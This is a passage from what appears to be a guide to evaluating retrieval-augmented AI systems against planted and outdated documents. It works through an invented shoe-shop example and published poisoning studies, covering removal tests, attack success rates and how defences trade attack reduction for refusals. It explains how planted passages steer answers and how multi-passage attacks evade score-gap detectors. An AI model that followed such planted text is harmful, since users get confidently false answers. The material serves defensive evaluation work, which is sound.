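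The study handles this with a group bootstrap, which draws whole groups at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original test, then recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Such corrections can be large. Miller found that allowing for groups roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per text. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a test of strategic reasoning, the grouped intervals were typically about four times as wide as those that ignored grouping.

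The 432-configuration study has a similar limit, because every configuration reuses the same 100 question pairs. Adding settings gives a fuller picture of those questions but provides little evidence about others. One remedy is a mixed model, a regression that can also estimate how much results vary from question to question. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend mixed models for AI tests in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, and use them to estimate the difficulty of individual questions.

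No correction can make up for having very few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals adjusted for grouping were too narrow in small tests. An evaluator with time to write ten more questions will usually learn more by spreading them across new documents than by asking them all about the same forged notice.

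## Finding what caused a wrong answer

Exposure and adoption show how far a false claim got, but they don't prove that a particular document caused the answer. If the shoe shop's assistant reads the old help article and replies "sixty days", it may have taken the figure from the article, or it might have given the same reply without reading it. To find out, the evaluator asks the same question several times, changing only the documents.

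### Five runs of the same question

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions about the shop's policies and picks one false answer for each. For every question, the evaluator also prepares an outdated page and a planted notice that both give this false answer. The model then answers each question under five conditions, with these invented results:

| Run | What the model receives | False answers |
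|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | The question alone | 20 |
| Clean retrieval | Passages from the shop's original collection | 12 |
| Honest error | Passages from the collection plus the outdated page | 27 |
| Compromised | Passages from the collection plus the planted notice, without the outdated page | 55 |
| Removal | The passages from the compromised run, minus the planted notice | 14 |

"False answers" here means replies that give the chosen false answer. The no-retrieval run shows how often the model gives that answer from stored knowledge or by guessing. In this example, ordinary retrieval reduces the count from 20 to 12.

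The model, its settings, the number of passages and the wording of the question must stay the same throughout. Wording alone can change the answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether 27 medical treatments work, without giving it any documents. Its answers matched the medical evidence 88.9% of the time when the question was neutral and 66.7% when the question assumed the opposite of what the evidence shows.

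### Separating honest error from compromise

Two subtractions separate the causes:

unreliable-content effect = honest-error run − clean run

extra effect of compromise = compromised run − honest-error run

In the example, the unreliable-content effect is 27 − 12, or 15 percentage points. The extra effect of compromise is 55 − 27, or 28 points. Someone who compared only the compromised and clean runs would blame the attacker for all 43 points, although an ordinary outdated page with the same claim would have caused 15 of them.

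With 100 questions, both estimates are rough. If the outdated page makes 17 answers false and 2 others stop being false, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point effect runs from about 7 to 23 points. If the planted notice makes 32 more answers false than the outdated page did and 4 others stop being false, the interval for the 28-point effect runs from about 18 to 38 points.

What the second effect measures depends on how the two documents differ. If the planted notice opens with the customer's question and cites a fake authority, the 28 points are the combined effect of those two features. If an intruder instead edits the official page to match the old article word for word, a system that sees only the text should give the same answers in both runs, apart from random variation. The second effect would then be close to zero, although the hijacked page would still do 15 points of damage.

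The removal run tests whether the planted notice caused the false answers. They fall from 55 to 14, close to the 12 with clean retrieval, so the notice explains nearly all of the increase. The two extra false answers may be random variation, which the evaluator can estimate by repeating the clean run. They may also occur because the notice pushed a useful passage out of the prompt, and deleting the notice does not restore it. If the count had fallen only to 40, the evaluator would need to look for another cause, such as a second copy of the notice.

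Removing the outdated page from the honest-error run would probably reduce false answers too. A removal test can therefore identify the document that caused a wrong answer, but it cannot show whether someone planted it.

These runs leave out one combination in the crossed design, accurate content from a compromised source. The evaluator can test it by repeating the clean run with a warning that an intruder controls the source, then counting how many previously correct answers are no longer correct.

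### Why the clean run matters

The study of common misconceptions by Yigit-Sert shows how misleading a result can be without this baseline. The table repeats its two earlier results, for Wikipedia passages and for false ones, and adds two mixtures. Each figure is the share of the model's correct no-retrieval answers that it lost:

| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
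| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 42 of its 74 correct answers with three false passages, but it also lost 28 with the Wikipedia passages and no false ones. The false passages therefore account for a net 14 questions, or 19 points. A single false passage accounts for only three questions. For Llama, the difference between three false passages and none is about 15 points. Llama did slightly better with three false passages than with two, by about one question.

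GPT-4o's wrong answers were also less confident with Wikipedia passages than with false ones. Yigit-Sert rated the confidence of each wrong answer as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral or 2 for assertive, and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with Wikipedia ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the Wikipedia average was at most 0.4, so at least 60% of those wrong answers were hedged. The share of lost correct answers counts a vague reply and a confident falsehood equally. Counting only replies that gave the false claim might have produced a much lower baseline and a larger effect.

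Some of the baseline loss may also be due to chance, because a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong the next time, even with no documents. A second no-retrieval run would show how often this happens. The false passages also replaced true ones, so the 19 points combine the effects of reading a falsehood and losing accurate evidence. The false passages are only a rough stand-in for honest mistakes because their tone is confident and academic.

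### Comparing human-written and adversarial documents

Amirshahi and colleagues offer some evidence on the second effect. They compared misleading health documents written by people with adversarial ones generated by language models. The human-written documents came from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, whose assessors had judged each one helpful or harmful. The adversarial documents came from an earlier project that had generated them using six methods.

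The researchers gave each model one document at a time. The table shows how often the answers matched the medical evidence on the 27 general health questions, using neutral wording:

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Helpful, human-written | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Harmful, human-written | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Harmful document, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 57.7% |
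| Harmful document, rewritten in another style | 60.7% | 55.9% |
| Helpful document with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| Generated using harmful examples from other questions | 20.5% | 25.3% |
| Generated using harmful examples from the same question | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Generated from scratch to support the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Some adversarial documents did far more damage than the human-written harmful ones, and others did less. For GPT-4.1, the share of correct answers was 33 points lower with documents generated from scratch than with the human-written harmful ones, and 25 points higher with paraphrased documents. The extra harm from compromise can therefore be negative, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a document is more dangerous because an attacker produced it.

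It is unclear why a paraphrase does less damage than the original. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that paraphrases inherit the limitations of existing harmful text. That may explain why they are weaker than documents written from scratch, but not why they are weaker than the texts they paraphrase. The model that wrote the paraphrases may have softened the false claims. Evaluators can check for this before running the test by confirming that each paraphrase keeps the original claim intact.

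The comparison is also looser than the one in the shop example because the human-written and adversarial documents do not make matching claims, and nobody knows why the human authors were wrong. Some may have made honest mistakes, and others may have been selling a remedy. The published confidence intervals treat the answers for hundreds of documents as independent, but those documents cover only 27 questions, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

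How the methods rank by damage also depends on the subject. Inverting the facts was slightly more damaging than human-written misinformation on general health questions, but less damaging on a separate set of 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments, where GPT-4.1 was right 78.8% of the time with inverted facts and 70.3% with human-written harmful documents. Documents written from scratch did the most damage on both sets, although GPT-4.1 still answered 19.2% of the COVID-19 questions correctly with them. Amirshahi and colleagues think developers may have trained models more thoroughly to resist misinformation about the pandemic.

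### Forced insertion and ordinary retrieval

In the tests by Yigit-Sert and by Amirshahi and colleagues described so far, the researchers put the documents directly in the prompt, a method called *forced insertion*. The model always receives the documents, so any difference between them comes from how the model handles them. With *ordinary retrieval*, the evaluator adds the document to the collection, and the model sees it only if the search returns it. This is closer to what users experience, but the result combines the document's effect on the search with its effect on the model.

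Running both versions shows how much each part contributes. In the shop example, ordinary retrieval gave 27 false answers with the outdated page and 55 with the planted notice, a gap of 28 points. Suppose forced insertion gives 45 and 58. The gap is only 13 points when the model always receives the document, so about 15 of the 28 points come from the search finding the notice more often. These invented results would fit an exposure of about 45% for the outdated page and 93% for the notice. The shop should start by finding out why the search returns the notice more often.

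With forced insertion, the evaluator has to decide where the document goes in the prompt and whether it replaces another passage or makes the prompt longer. These details are set automatically in ordinary retrieval. They should be the same for the honest and planted documents.

*Architecture Matters* comes closest to measuring both effects with ordinary retrieval. It includes a clean run, and its plain and attack passages give the same false answer. In the clean run, ordinary RAG answered 92.0% of the 921 questions correctly, so it could have given that false answer to at most 8% of them. With the plain passage, the attack success rate was 32.8%, so the unreliable-content effect is between about 25 and 33 percentage points.

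The study also splits the extra effect of the attack passage into wording, measured on questions where the search found both passages, and retrieval. The table sets the earlier result for ordinary RAG beside those for the other three designs, in percentage points:

| System | Extra effect | Due to wording | Due to retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.2 | 32.2 | 18.0 |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | 34.5 | 30.2 | 4.3 |
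| Recursive system that searches whole articles | 8.4 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Debate between copies of the model | 17.7 | −1.8 | 19.5 |

The attack's wording gave it no measurable advantage against the debate system (the 95% interval for the wording's contribution runs from −7.2 to 3.8). The debate system was still not robust, because the attack succeeded about 50% of the time with either wording when the false passage reached the system.

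The study calls this split observational. In three of the four designs, the search found the plain passage for only 61.5% of questions, and a false claim may mislead the model more or less easily on those questions than on the rest. Inserting both passages for all 921 questions would remove that uncertainty. The study also keeps source trust constant and does not remove the passages afterwards, so it covers only part of the five-run design.

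Its question-by-question results give another reason to be careful with averages. Against ordinary RAG, the attack passage succeeded where the plain one failed on 472 questions, and the reverse happened on only 10. Against the recursive system, the counts were 136 and 59. The 8.4-point effect reflects only the difference between those two counts, so it doesn't show that the plain passage worked better on 59 questions. Each question was answered only once per condition, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance.

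Even when a search component chooses the passages, a realistic test of ordinary retrieval needs a collection in which planted documents are about as rare as the evaluator expects them to be in use. Amirshahi and colleagues also had a ranking model pick the best ten passages for each question. On general health, about 94% of the chosen passages were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. But the ranking model could choose only from the test documents, 77% of which were adversarial.

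### What removal tests have found

*Prevented is Not Protected*, by Dahal and Xiong, introduces a procedure called Aligned RAG Evaluation. For each question, it saves four answers, covering clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without a defence. The question, target answer, model and method of generating text are the same for all four. It also saves the retrieved passages, so the researchers can delete some of them and rerun the model.

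The main experiment used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The researchers planted one or five PoisonedRAG passages per question, retrieved the top five passages, and had Llama 3 8B answer. They counted a poisoned answer as new if it contained the attacker's target answer and the clean answer did not. They then deleted the planted passages, kept the others in order, and checked whether the target answer disappeared. In an additional test on HotpotQA, they retrieved ten passages.

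| Questions | Planted passages per question | Passages retrieved | Target in clean answer | Target in poisoned answer | New cases | New cases that disappeared on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 5 | 17 | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 5 | 17 | 96 | 79 | 74 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 10 | 15 | 78 | 64 | 62 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 5 | 2 | 64 | 62 | 60 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 92 | 90 | 87 |

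To identify which errors an attack caused, the evaluator has to compare the clean and poisoned answers to each question. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, 60 answers contained the target, but 14 of them had already contained it with clean retrieval, so only 46 were new. Subtracting the clean total of 17 from 60 would undercount the new cases as 43, because three other questions had the target in their clean answers but not in their poisoned ones.

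On Natural Questions with five planted passages, 87 of the 90 new cases disappeared when the researchers removed those passages. This is strong evidence that those 87 answers depended on the planted text. However, the researchers counted any mention of the target as a case, even if the model rejected it, so the model had not accepted the false claim in all 87.

The test did not replace the deleted passages with new ones from the search, which limits what the five-passage results can show. On HotpotQA, the five planted passages were the only passages in every prompt, so deleting them left the model with no evidence, as in a no-retrieval run, and did not restore the evidence from the clean run. If the target answer disappears, the model may have given the correct answer, a different wrong answer or no answer.

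The ten-passage test is more informative because at least five legitimate passages remained after removal. The target answer still disappeared in 62 of the 64 new cases. An evaluator can test whether the system recovers fully by deleting the planted documents from the collection, searching again so that other passages can move up in the ranking, and counting correct answers as well as target answers.

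### When removing one passage gives the wrong answer

In a test, the evaluator knows which passages to remove. An operator investigating a customer's complaint usually does not, and may have to remove them one at a time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this:

score = P(claim with the document) − P(claim without the document)

Suppose the assistant answers "sixty days" in eight of ten runs with the forum post in its prompt and in one of ten without it. The post's score is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7. This score is better evidence of what caused the answer than the assistant's own citations. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites a finding that up to 57% of citations in systems of this kind are added after the model has answered from stored knowledge and then found a passage to match.

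The score can miss a cause when several passages make the same claim. If the shoe customer posts his notice twice and either copy is enough to produce the false answer, removing one doesn't change the answer, so both score close to zero. *Prevented is Not Protected* suggests that this could happen often. In all 96 cases with five planted passages on HotpotQA, at least one passage was enough by itself to reproduce the target. The same was true in 91 of 92 cases on Natural Questions. An operator should therefore also remove similar passages as a group and test each passage alone.

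A high score also does not mean that a passage is false. *RAGuard* (2026) points out that a correct passage and a poisoned one can both be highly important to an answer. Its method, which is different from Cheng and colleagues' filter of the same name, looks for documents whose removal makes the model's answer more stable or less uncertain. That may help when one false passage conflicts with several true ones, but a prompt full of false passages that agree with each other could also produce a very stable answer.

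*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a wrong answer back to the planted texts and tests two existing attribution tools on poisoned Natural Questions. Both tools performed poorly, which the paper attributes largely to their using a single measure of each text's contribution. The paper also considers the case where several attackers target the same question with different false answers and a user reports only one of those answers. Removing the texts behind the reported answer could then allow another attacker's answer to appear, so the operator should ask the question again after every repair.

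Removing passages one at a time works least well when a false answer depends on both a planted passage and a legitimate one. Suppose the shop's genuine product page describes a pair of trainers as "clearance footwear", and a planted post says customers can return clearance footwear for sixty days. Neither text gives a return period for those trainers, but a model that combines them will answer "sixty days".

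*Prevented is Not Protected* tests for this by running each question with four versions of the prompt: with both the legitimate and the planted passage, with only the legitimate one, with only the planted one, and with neither. The other retrieved passages stay the same. A case counts as strict only if the target appears when both passages are present and in none of the other three versions.

The researchers tested this on 311 HotpotQA questions. The search retrieved both passages for 149 questions, and 27 of the 311 answers contained the target. In 17 of those 27, the planted passage was enough by itself. Only 7 cases were strict, which is 2.3% of all questions and 4.7% of those for which both passages reached the prompt. There were two strict cases with a different retriever and none with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, so this attack rarely worked as intended.

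In a strict case, removing either passage makes the false answer disappear. An operator who removed passages one at a time would see equally high scores for the genuine product page and the planted post, and would have to check both against the shop's policy to know which to delete.

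## What a single attack success rate hides

Evaluators have to summarise their results for whoever is choosing a system or a defence, and most studies of planted documents do this with the attack success rate (ASR). But two systems with the same rate can fail in different situations, and a defence can lower the rate without making the answers more useful.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the shoe shop tests two assistants on 200 questions. The search returns an outdated page for 100 of the questions and a planted notice for the other 100.

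| | False claims adopted from outdated pages | False claims adopted from planted notices | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 25% |
| System Y | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 25% |

The combined rates match only because the test used equal numbers of outdated and planted pages. If 95% of the bad pages in real use are outdated and 5% are planted, the rates are very different:

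System X: 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 10% = 38.5%

System Y: 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%

An ordinary attack success rate is measured only on the attacked questions, so it would be 10% for System X and 40% for System Y. A shop that chose X for its lower rate would get the assistant that misleads more customers, because X would give more than three times as many false answers as Y.

With this mix, Y would be the worse choice only if each planted answer cost the shop more than 19 times as much as an honest mistake. The mix can also change, because an attacker who learns that planted notices work on Y has a reason to plant more. Evaluators cannot know the mix and the costs for every operator, so they should publish the two rates separately and let each operator apply its own weights.

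### Errors that a defence adds

A defence can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* measures this by comparing its four saved answers per question. Dahal and Xiong define five quantities, all as shares of the full set of questions:

- **Prevented (P):** with poisoned retrieval, the target answer appears without the defence and disappears with it.
- **Introduced (J):** with poisoned retrieval, the target answer appears only with the defence.
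- **Net reduction (N):** P − J.
- **Clean change (H):** with clean retrieval, the rate of target answers with the defence minus the rate without it.
- **Contrast (Γ, the Greek letter gamma):** N + H.

Dahal and Xiong tested several defences, including *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which works in two stages. It first applies the filter for groups of similar passages mentioned earlier. The model then compares the remaining passages with its stored knowledge and answers from the more reliable source. Dahal and Xiong adapted the released code to their own test set-up, so their results describe the adapted version, not the original system.

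On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, the number of answers containing the target was 60 both with and without the adapter. The adapter prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others, so N was zero. With clean retrieval, the adapter raised the number of target answers from 17 to 29, so H and Γ were both 12 points.

Γ can be positive even when the adapter only makes the system worse, because Γ measures how much less the planted passages add to the error rate. The passages raised the number of errors from 17 to 60 without the adapter and from 29 to 60 with it, so the increase fell from 43 to 31. It fell only because the system with the adapter made 12 more errors when nobody was attacking it.

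The table gives the results for all three defences that changed how the model answers. KeywordAgg, adapted from the RobustRAG system, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. The cautionary instruction tells the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| Questions | Defence | Target answers, poisoned | Target answers, clean | N | H | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
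| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 60 → 60 | 17 → 7 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA | Cautionary instruction | 60 → 72 | 17 → 4 | −12 | −13 | −25 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG adapter | 60 → 60 | 17 → 29 | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 64 → 42 | 2 → 3 | +22 | +1 | +23 |
| Natural Questions | Cautionary instruction | 64 → 70 | 2 → 1 | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG adapter | 64 → 46 | 2 → 11 | +18 | +9 | +27 |

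The TrustRAG adapter has the highest Γ on both question sets. Yet KeywordAgg left no more target answers than the adapter did when retrieval was poisoned, and far fewer when it was clean. An evaluator who reports Γ should therefore also give N, H and the original counts.

The estimate of zero for TrustRAG on HotpotQA is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −12 to 13 points. The even split also depended partly on the settings. When Dahal and Xiong changed how the retriever encoded passages, the adapter still prevented 21 target answers but introduced only 10 in one version and 12 in another.

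Some evaluations cannot detect errors that a defence introduces. *InceptionRAG* (2026), which presents a stealthier poisoning attack, saves computing time by testing defences only on questions where the attack has already succeeded. Its "bypass rate" is the share of those attacks that still succeed. In the HotpotQA test, 40 of the original 60 target answers survived the TrustRAG adapter, which would give a bypass rate of 67%. That suggests the defence stopped a third of the attacks, but 20 new target answers appeared, so the total was still 60. The bypass rate is useful for comparing attacks but not for choosing a defence.

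### When a mention counts as a success

All the counts above come from string matching, the method PoisonedRAG used. This method would count "One post gives sixty days, but the shop's policy is thirty" as a successful attack.

Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of HotpotQA answers whose label changed with the TrustRAG adapter. According to the labels, the adapter had prevented 20 successful attacks and introduced 20 others, for no net improvement. Dahal and Xiong confirmed 16 of the 20 it prevented but only 6 of the 20 it introduced. In the other 14 answers labeled as new successes, the model had mentioned the attacker's target answer while questioning or rejecting it. By their count, the adapter produced a net improvement of 10 answers.

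Their audit could not catch every change. Another 40 answers contained the target both with and without the adapter, and some of those may have gone from accepting the claim to rejecting it. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply endorsed the target, without telling it which defence was in use. It could also answer "uncertain".

| Questions | Defence | Contains the target | Endorses the target | Uncertain |
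|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | KeywordAgg | 60 | 34 | 13 |
| HotpotQA | Cautionary instruction | 72 | 61 | 10 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG adapter | 60 | 11 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | None | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 | 13 |
| Natural Questions | Cautionary instruction | 70 | 55 | 13 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG adapter | 46 | 7 | 11 |

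Changing the scoring rule made the adapter clearly the best defence on HotpotQA, where it had appeared to have no effect. Even if all 10 of its uncertain answers endorsed the target, it would have 21 endorsements, well below the 35 definite endorsements without a defence. On Natural Questions, the change reversed the order of KeywordAgg and TrustRAG.

String matching made some defences look worse than they were, but it made the cautionary instruction look better than it was on HotpotQA. The instruction increased mentions by 12 and endorsements by 26, so counting mentions understated the harm. Evaluators therefore can't correct string-matching scores by subtracting a standard allowance for rejected claims.

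The judge also makes mistakes. Dahal and Xiong labelled 100 replies without knowing which system had produced them, and deliberately included many difficult cases. When the judge gave a definite verdict on endorsement, it agreed with them on 64 of 69 replies. It was uncertain about another 26. On whether the answer was correct, it agreed with them on 50 of the 68 replies where it gave a definite verdict, or only 50 of 98 if uncertain verdicts count as disagreements.

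The test shows that the TrustRAG adapter reduced endorsement of false claims, but that weakness leaves open whether its answers remained useful. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, the judge marked 29 of the adapter's answers as correct and was uncertain about 147, so the adapter's true accuracy could be anywhere from 14.5% to 88%, even if every definite verdict was right. The adapter's replies to clean questions were long, with a median of about 170 words, which may have made them hard to judge.

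Saving replies incorrectly can distort the results even more than scoring them incorrectly. An early version of the researchers' code kept only the first line of each KeywordAgg reply. On HotpotQA, string matching then found 23 target answers with one planted passage and 26 with five. After the researchers recovered the full replies, the counts were 60 and 91.

A stricter rule can miss successful attacks. In the building-rules study, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, an attack counts as successful only if the reply contains the false value, omits every correct value and is not a refusal. By that rule, the invented amendments described earlier never succeeded, although all 18 replies presented the false value as current.

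### When refusing to answer looks like protection

A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their TrustRAG paper and report accuracy beside ASR. In one test with Mistral Nemo 12B and one planted passage for each HotpotQA question, their full system reduced the ASR from 68% to 13% and raised accuracy from 28% to 74%. The rise in accuracy shows that the ASR didn't fall simply because the system refused most questions, but the two figures together account for only 87% of the answers and don't explain the other 13%.

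The building-rules study shows what can happen when a defence relies on refusals. The researcher attacked 72 questions and asked each one three times under every combination of three defences. The first defence blocks passages from documents that are not on an approved list. The second checks each sentence of the reply against its cited sources and, if it cannot confirm one, replaces the whole reply with advice to consult the original text. The third, which checks the system's graph of extracted facts, had no measurable effect and does not appear in the table.

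| Defence | ASR | Refused | Correct, all attacked questions | Correct, when it answered | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Sentence check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 32.1% |

Anyone choosing by ASR alone would use both defences. Compared with no defence, however, using both cut the number of attacked questions answered correctly by more than half, and the system also refused most unattacked questions. Its 84.0% accuracy when it did answer is also a poor summary, because it excludes the more than three-quarters of attacked questions that the system refused. Counting refusals as wrong answers gives a fairer comparison.

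The sentence check lowered the attack success rate only by withholding answers it could not confirm, whether they were true or false. In the main run, it never flagged a reply as contradicted by a cited source, so the reduction did not come from detecting false claims.

The approved list performed much better, but it does not check whether a document is true either, so it could block a genuine new rule. To test this, the researcher added a real 2026 amendment but left it off the list. The system still answered 17 of 20 questions about the amendment correctly, compared with 16 when it was listed. The list had blocked the amendment's passages, but their wording still reached the model through summaries in the graph, which the list does not screen. Planted text could get through the same way, so in this system the list gave less protection than its design suggests.

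### Errors that do unequal damage

Suppose two attacks on the shoe shop each succeed on 20 of 100 questions. One makes the assistant give the wrong closing time, so some customers make a wasted trip. The other makes it promise refunds that the shop does not owe. Both have an ASR of 20%, but the refund attack probably costs the shop far more.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* for AI agents that store notes and use them in later tasks. (They are not the team behind PoisonedRAG.) In one example, an attacker replaces a note requiring a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500 with a note that a particular account is already authorised.

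Their measure compares the same tasks with the original and altered notes:

severity = average loss with altered notes − average loss with original notes

The loss is the share of a task's requirements that the agent fails to meet, from 0 to 1. If an agent misses 10% of the requirements with the original notes and 25% with the altered ones, the severity is 0.15.

The researchers drew up a fixed list of plausible alterations and compared ways of choosing from it. Choosing the alteration most likely to succeed raised the ASR by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice but raised severity by only 0.013. Choosing the most damaging alteration raised severity by 0.100, while the ASR stayed high. These results concern an agent's memory and may not carry over to retrieved documents. The loss also counts every requirement equally, so it would not distinguish a small improper refund from a large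 one.

The building-rules study has an example closer to ordinary RAG. For 127 questions, the researcher planted a false value that loosened a safety rule in one run and a false value that tightened it in another. Each version succeeded on 18.1% of the questions. The looser rule could lead a reader to build an escape stair too narrow for people to get out safely, while the stricter rule would mostly lead them to waste money.

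Combining severity and frequency into a single score is difficult. The study gave each of its 150 questions a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for legal compliance or 1 for anything else. This weighting changed the error rate by only half a percentage point on average. One reason is that 93 questions had the top weight, so the weighted rate could never exceed the ordinary one by more than about 17%. The weights were also unreliable, since a second, blind rating matched the first on only 91 questions (a kappa of 0.23). Reporting results separately for each severity level would avoid the need for exact weights, but raters would still have to agree on the levels.

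An ASR also gives the same weight to a hesitant false answer and a confident one, although the confident one can do more damage. In an additional run, the researcher asked the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Of the answers it rated 5, 91.4% were correct on the clean collection but only 61.6% on the poisoned one, where the model still gave three-quarters of its answers the top rating.

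### One planted passage or five

The size of the attack can change which defence works. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that examine the retrieval scores of the passages in the prompt and make the system abstain if the pattern looks unusual. One detects a large gap between scores and another detects a wide spread. The researchers set both thresholds to flag about 1% of clean questions.

On HotpotQA, each detector caught 59 of the 60 target answers with one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 with five. On Natural Questions, the gap detector caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

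A single planted passage that closely matches the question scores well above the genuine ones, for example 0.95 against 0.70. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, planted text with similar scores filled all five places in the prompt, so the detectors had no gap to find. Detection failed in the same way with a different answering model and with two other ways of encoding the passages. Even with thresholds relaxed to flag about 20% of clean questions, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96.

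The TrustRAG adapter had the opposite pattern because its first stage looks for groups of similar passages. The table shows how many target answers remained on 100 HotpotQA questions, by string matching:

| Planted passages per question | No defence | Gap detector | TrustRAG adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Five | 96 | 96 | 32 |
| Average | 78 | 48.5 | 46 |

The two defences look about equally good on average, but the detector nearly eliminates the small attack and does nothing about the large one. String matching also exaggerates the adapter's failures, but rescoring the answers would not remove the detector's weakness. Because attackers choose how many passages to plant, an evaluator should report each attack size separately and highlight the worst result.

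Attack size also matters even when the search always finds the planted text. In the building-rules study, a single planted passage reached the model every time, but increasing the number of passages from one to five still raised the average ASR from 13% to 24%. The share of replies that omitted the correct value rose from 37% to 61%. Most of those replies did not count towards the ASR, although they failed to tell the reader the rule.

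### Why the rate is still worth reporting

Despite these problems, the ASR is useful because it measures how often an attacker can make the system give a particular false answer. A fraudster who plants a fake phone number needs the assistant to repeat that number, and a general error rate would not measure how often it does.

The ASR is also practical to compute, because a program can search thousands of replies for a phrase in seconds and get the same result every time. A model judge needs a separate request for each reply, may not give a clear verdict, and may change when its provider updates it. Other simple measures can be much worse than the ASR. The building-rules study also checked whether each reply exactly matched the reference answer, and none of the 4,647 replies did, because the system wrote fuller answers than the reference.

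The strongest reason to keep the ASR is that it allows comparison with earlier work. However, studies use the name for several different measures:

| Study | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | The reply contains the target answer |
| *InceptionRAG* | The reply contains the target answer or a listed paraphrase of it |
| *TrustRAG* | The attack misleads the system into an incorrect answer |
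| Building-rules study | The reply contains the false value, omits every correct value and is not a refusal |
| *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* | The agent completes the task with its original memory and fails after the attack |

An evaluator who wants comparable results should therefore state the rule and, if possible, calculate the ASR by simple string matching as well as by a better method. Saving the full replies makes this easy and lets other researchers apply a new rule later without rerunning the system.

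### A results table for the shoe shop

The following table shows the ASR beside the measures it hides. The results are invented and extend the previous section's example of 100 shop questions. The shop is considering a filter that removes suspicious forum posts and makes the assistant more cautious about sources under a security alert. Each cell gives the result without the filter, then with it. All numbers except adoption are counts out of 100 questions.

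| Measure | Clean retrieval | Accurate page under a security alert | Outdated page | One planted notice | Five planted notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR by string matching | – | – | – | 58 → 29 | 82 → 77 |
| Exposure | – | – | 45 → 44 | 93 → 20 | 100 → 92 |
| Adoption | – | – | 44% → 43% | 58% → 60% | 80% → 77% |
| False claim endorsed | 12 → 12 | 12 → 8 | 27 → 26 | 55 → 20 | 80 → 72 |
| Correct | 80 → 70 | 80 → 45 | 65 → 57 | 38 → 55 | 15 → 16 |
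| Other wrong answer | 5 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5 | 3 → 3 |
| Abstained | 3 → 13 | 3 → 43 | 3 → 12 | 3 → 20 | 2 → 9 |
| Prevented / introduced | 1 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 38 / 3 | 10 / 2 |

The last row counts changes in whether the assistant endorses the false claim. A full report would add confidence intervals, the number of answers the judge could not classify, and separate results for questions where mistakes have serious consequences.

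A supplier could truthfully advertise that the filter halves the ASR, from 58% to 29%. The exposure and adoption rates show that the filter achieves this by keeping the planted notice out of the prompt, and that the model is no better at resisting a notice that gets through. The filter also fails against five planted notices, hardly affects outdated pages, and gives the shop 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions even when nothing is wrong with the sources.

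If 95% of the shop's bad pages are outdated and the other 5% are single planted notices, the filter would reduce false answers to the affected questions from 28.4% to 25.7%, but it would also reduce correct answers from about 64% to 57%. A shop that rarely faces attacks might do better to spend the money on deleting its old help articles.

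## Testing live services whose sources cannot be controlled

An outsider who tests ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cannot add or delete documents in the collection being searched, or see everything the search returned. Publishing a false page to see whether a chatbot repeats it is unacceptable, because real people could read it and the chatbot could spread it. The evaluator therefore has to use false claims that are already circulating. Such an audit can measure how often a service misleads people who ask about those claims, but it gives much weaker evidence about why.

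### Choosing claims and wording the questions

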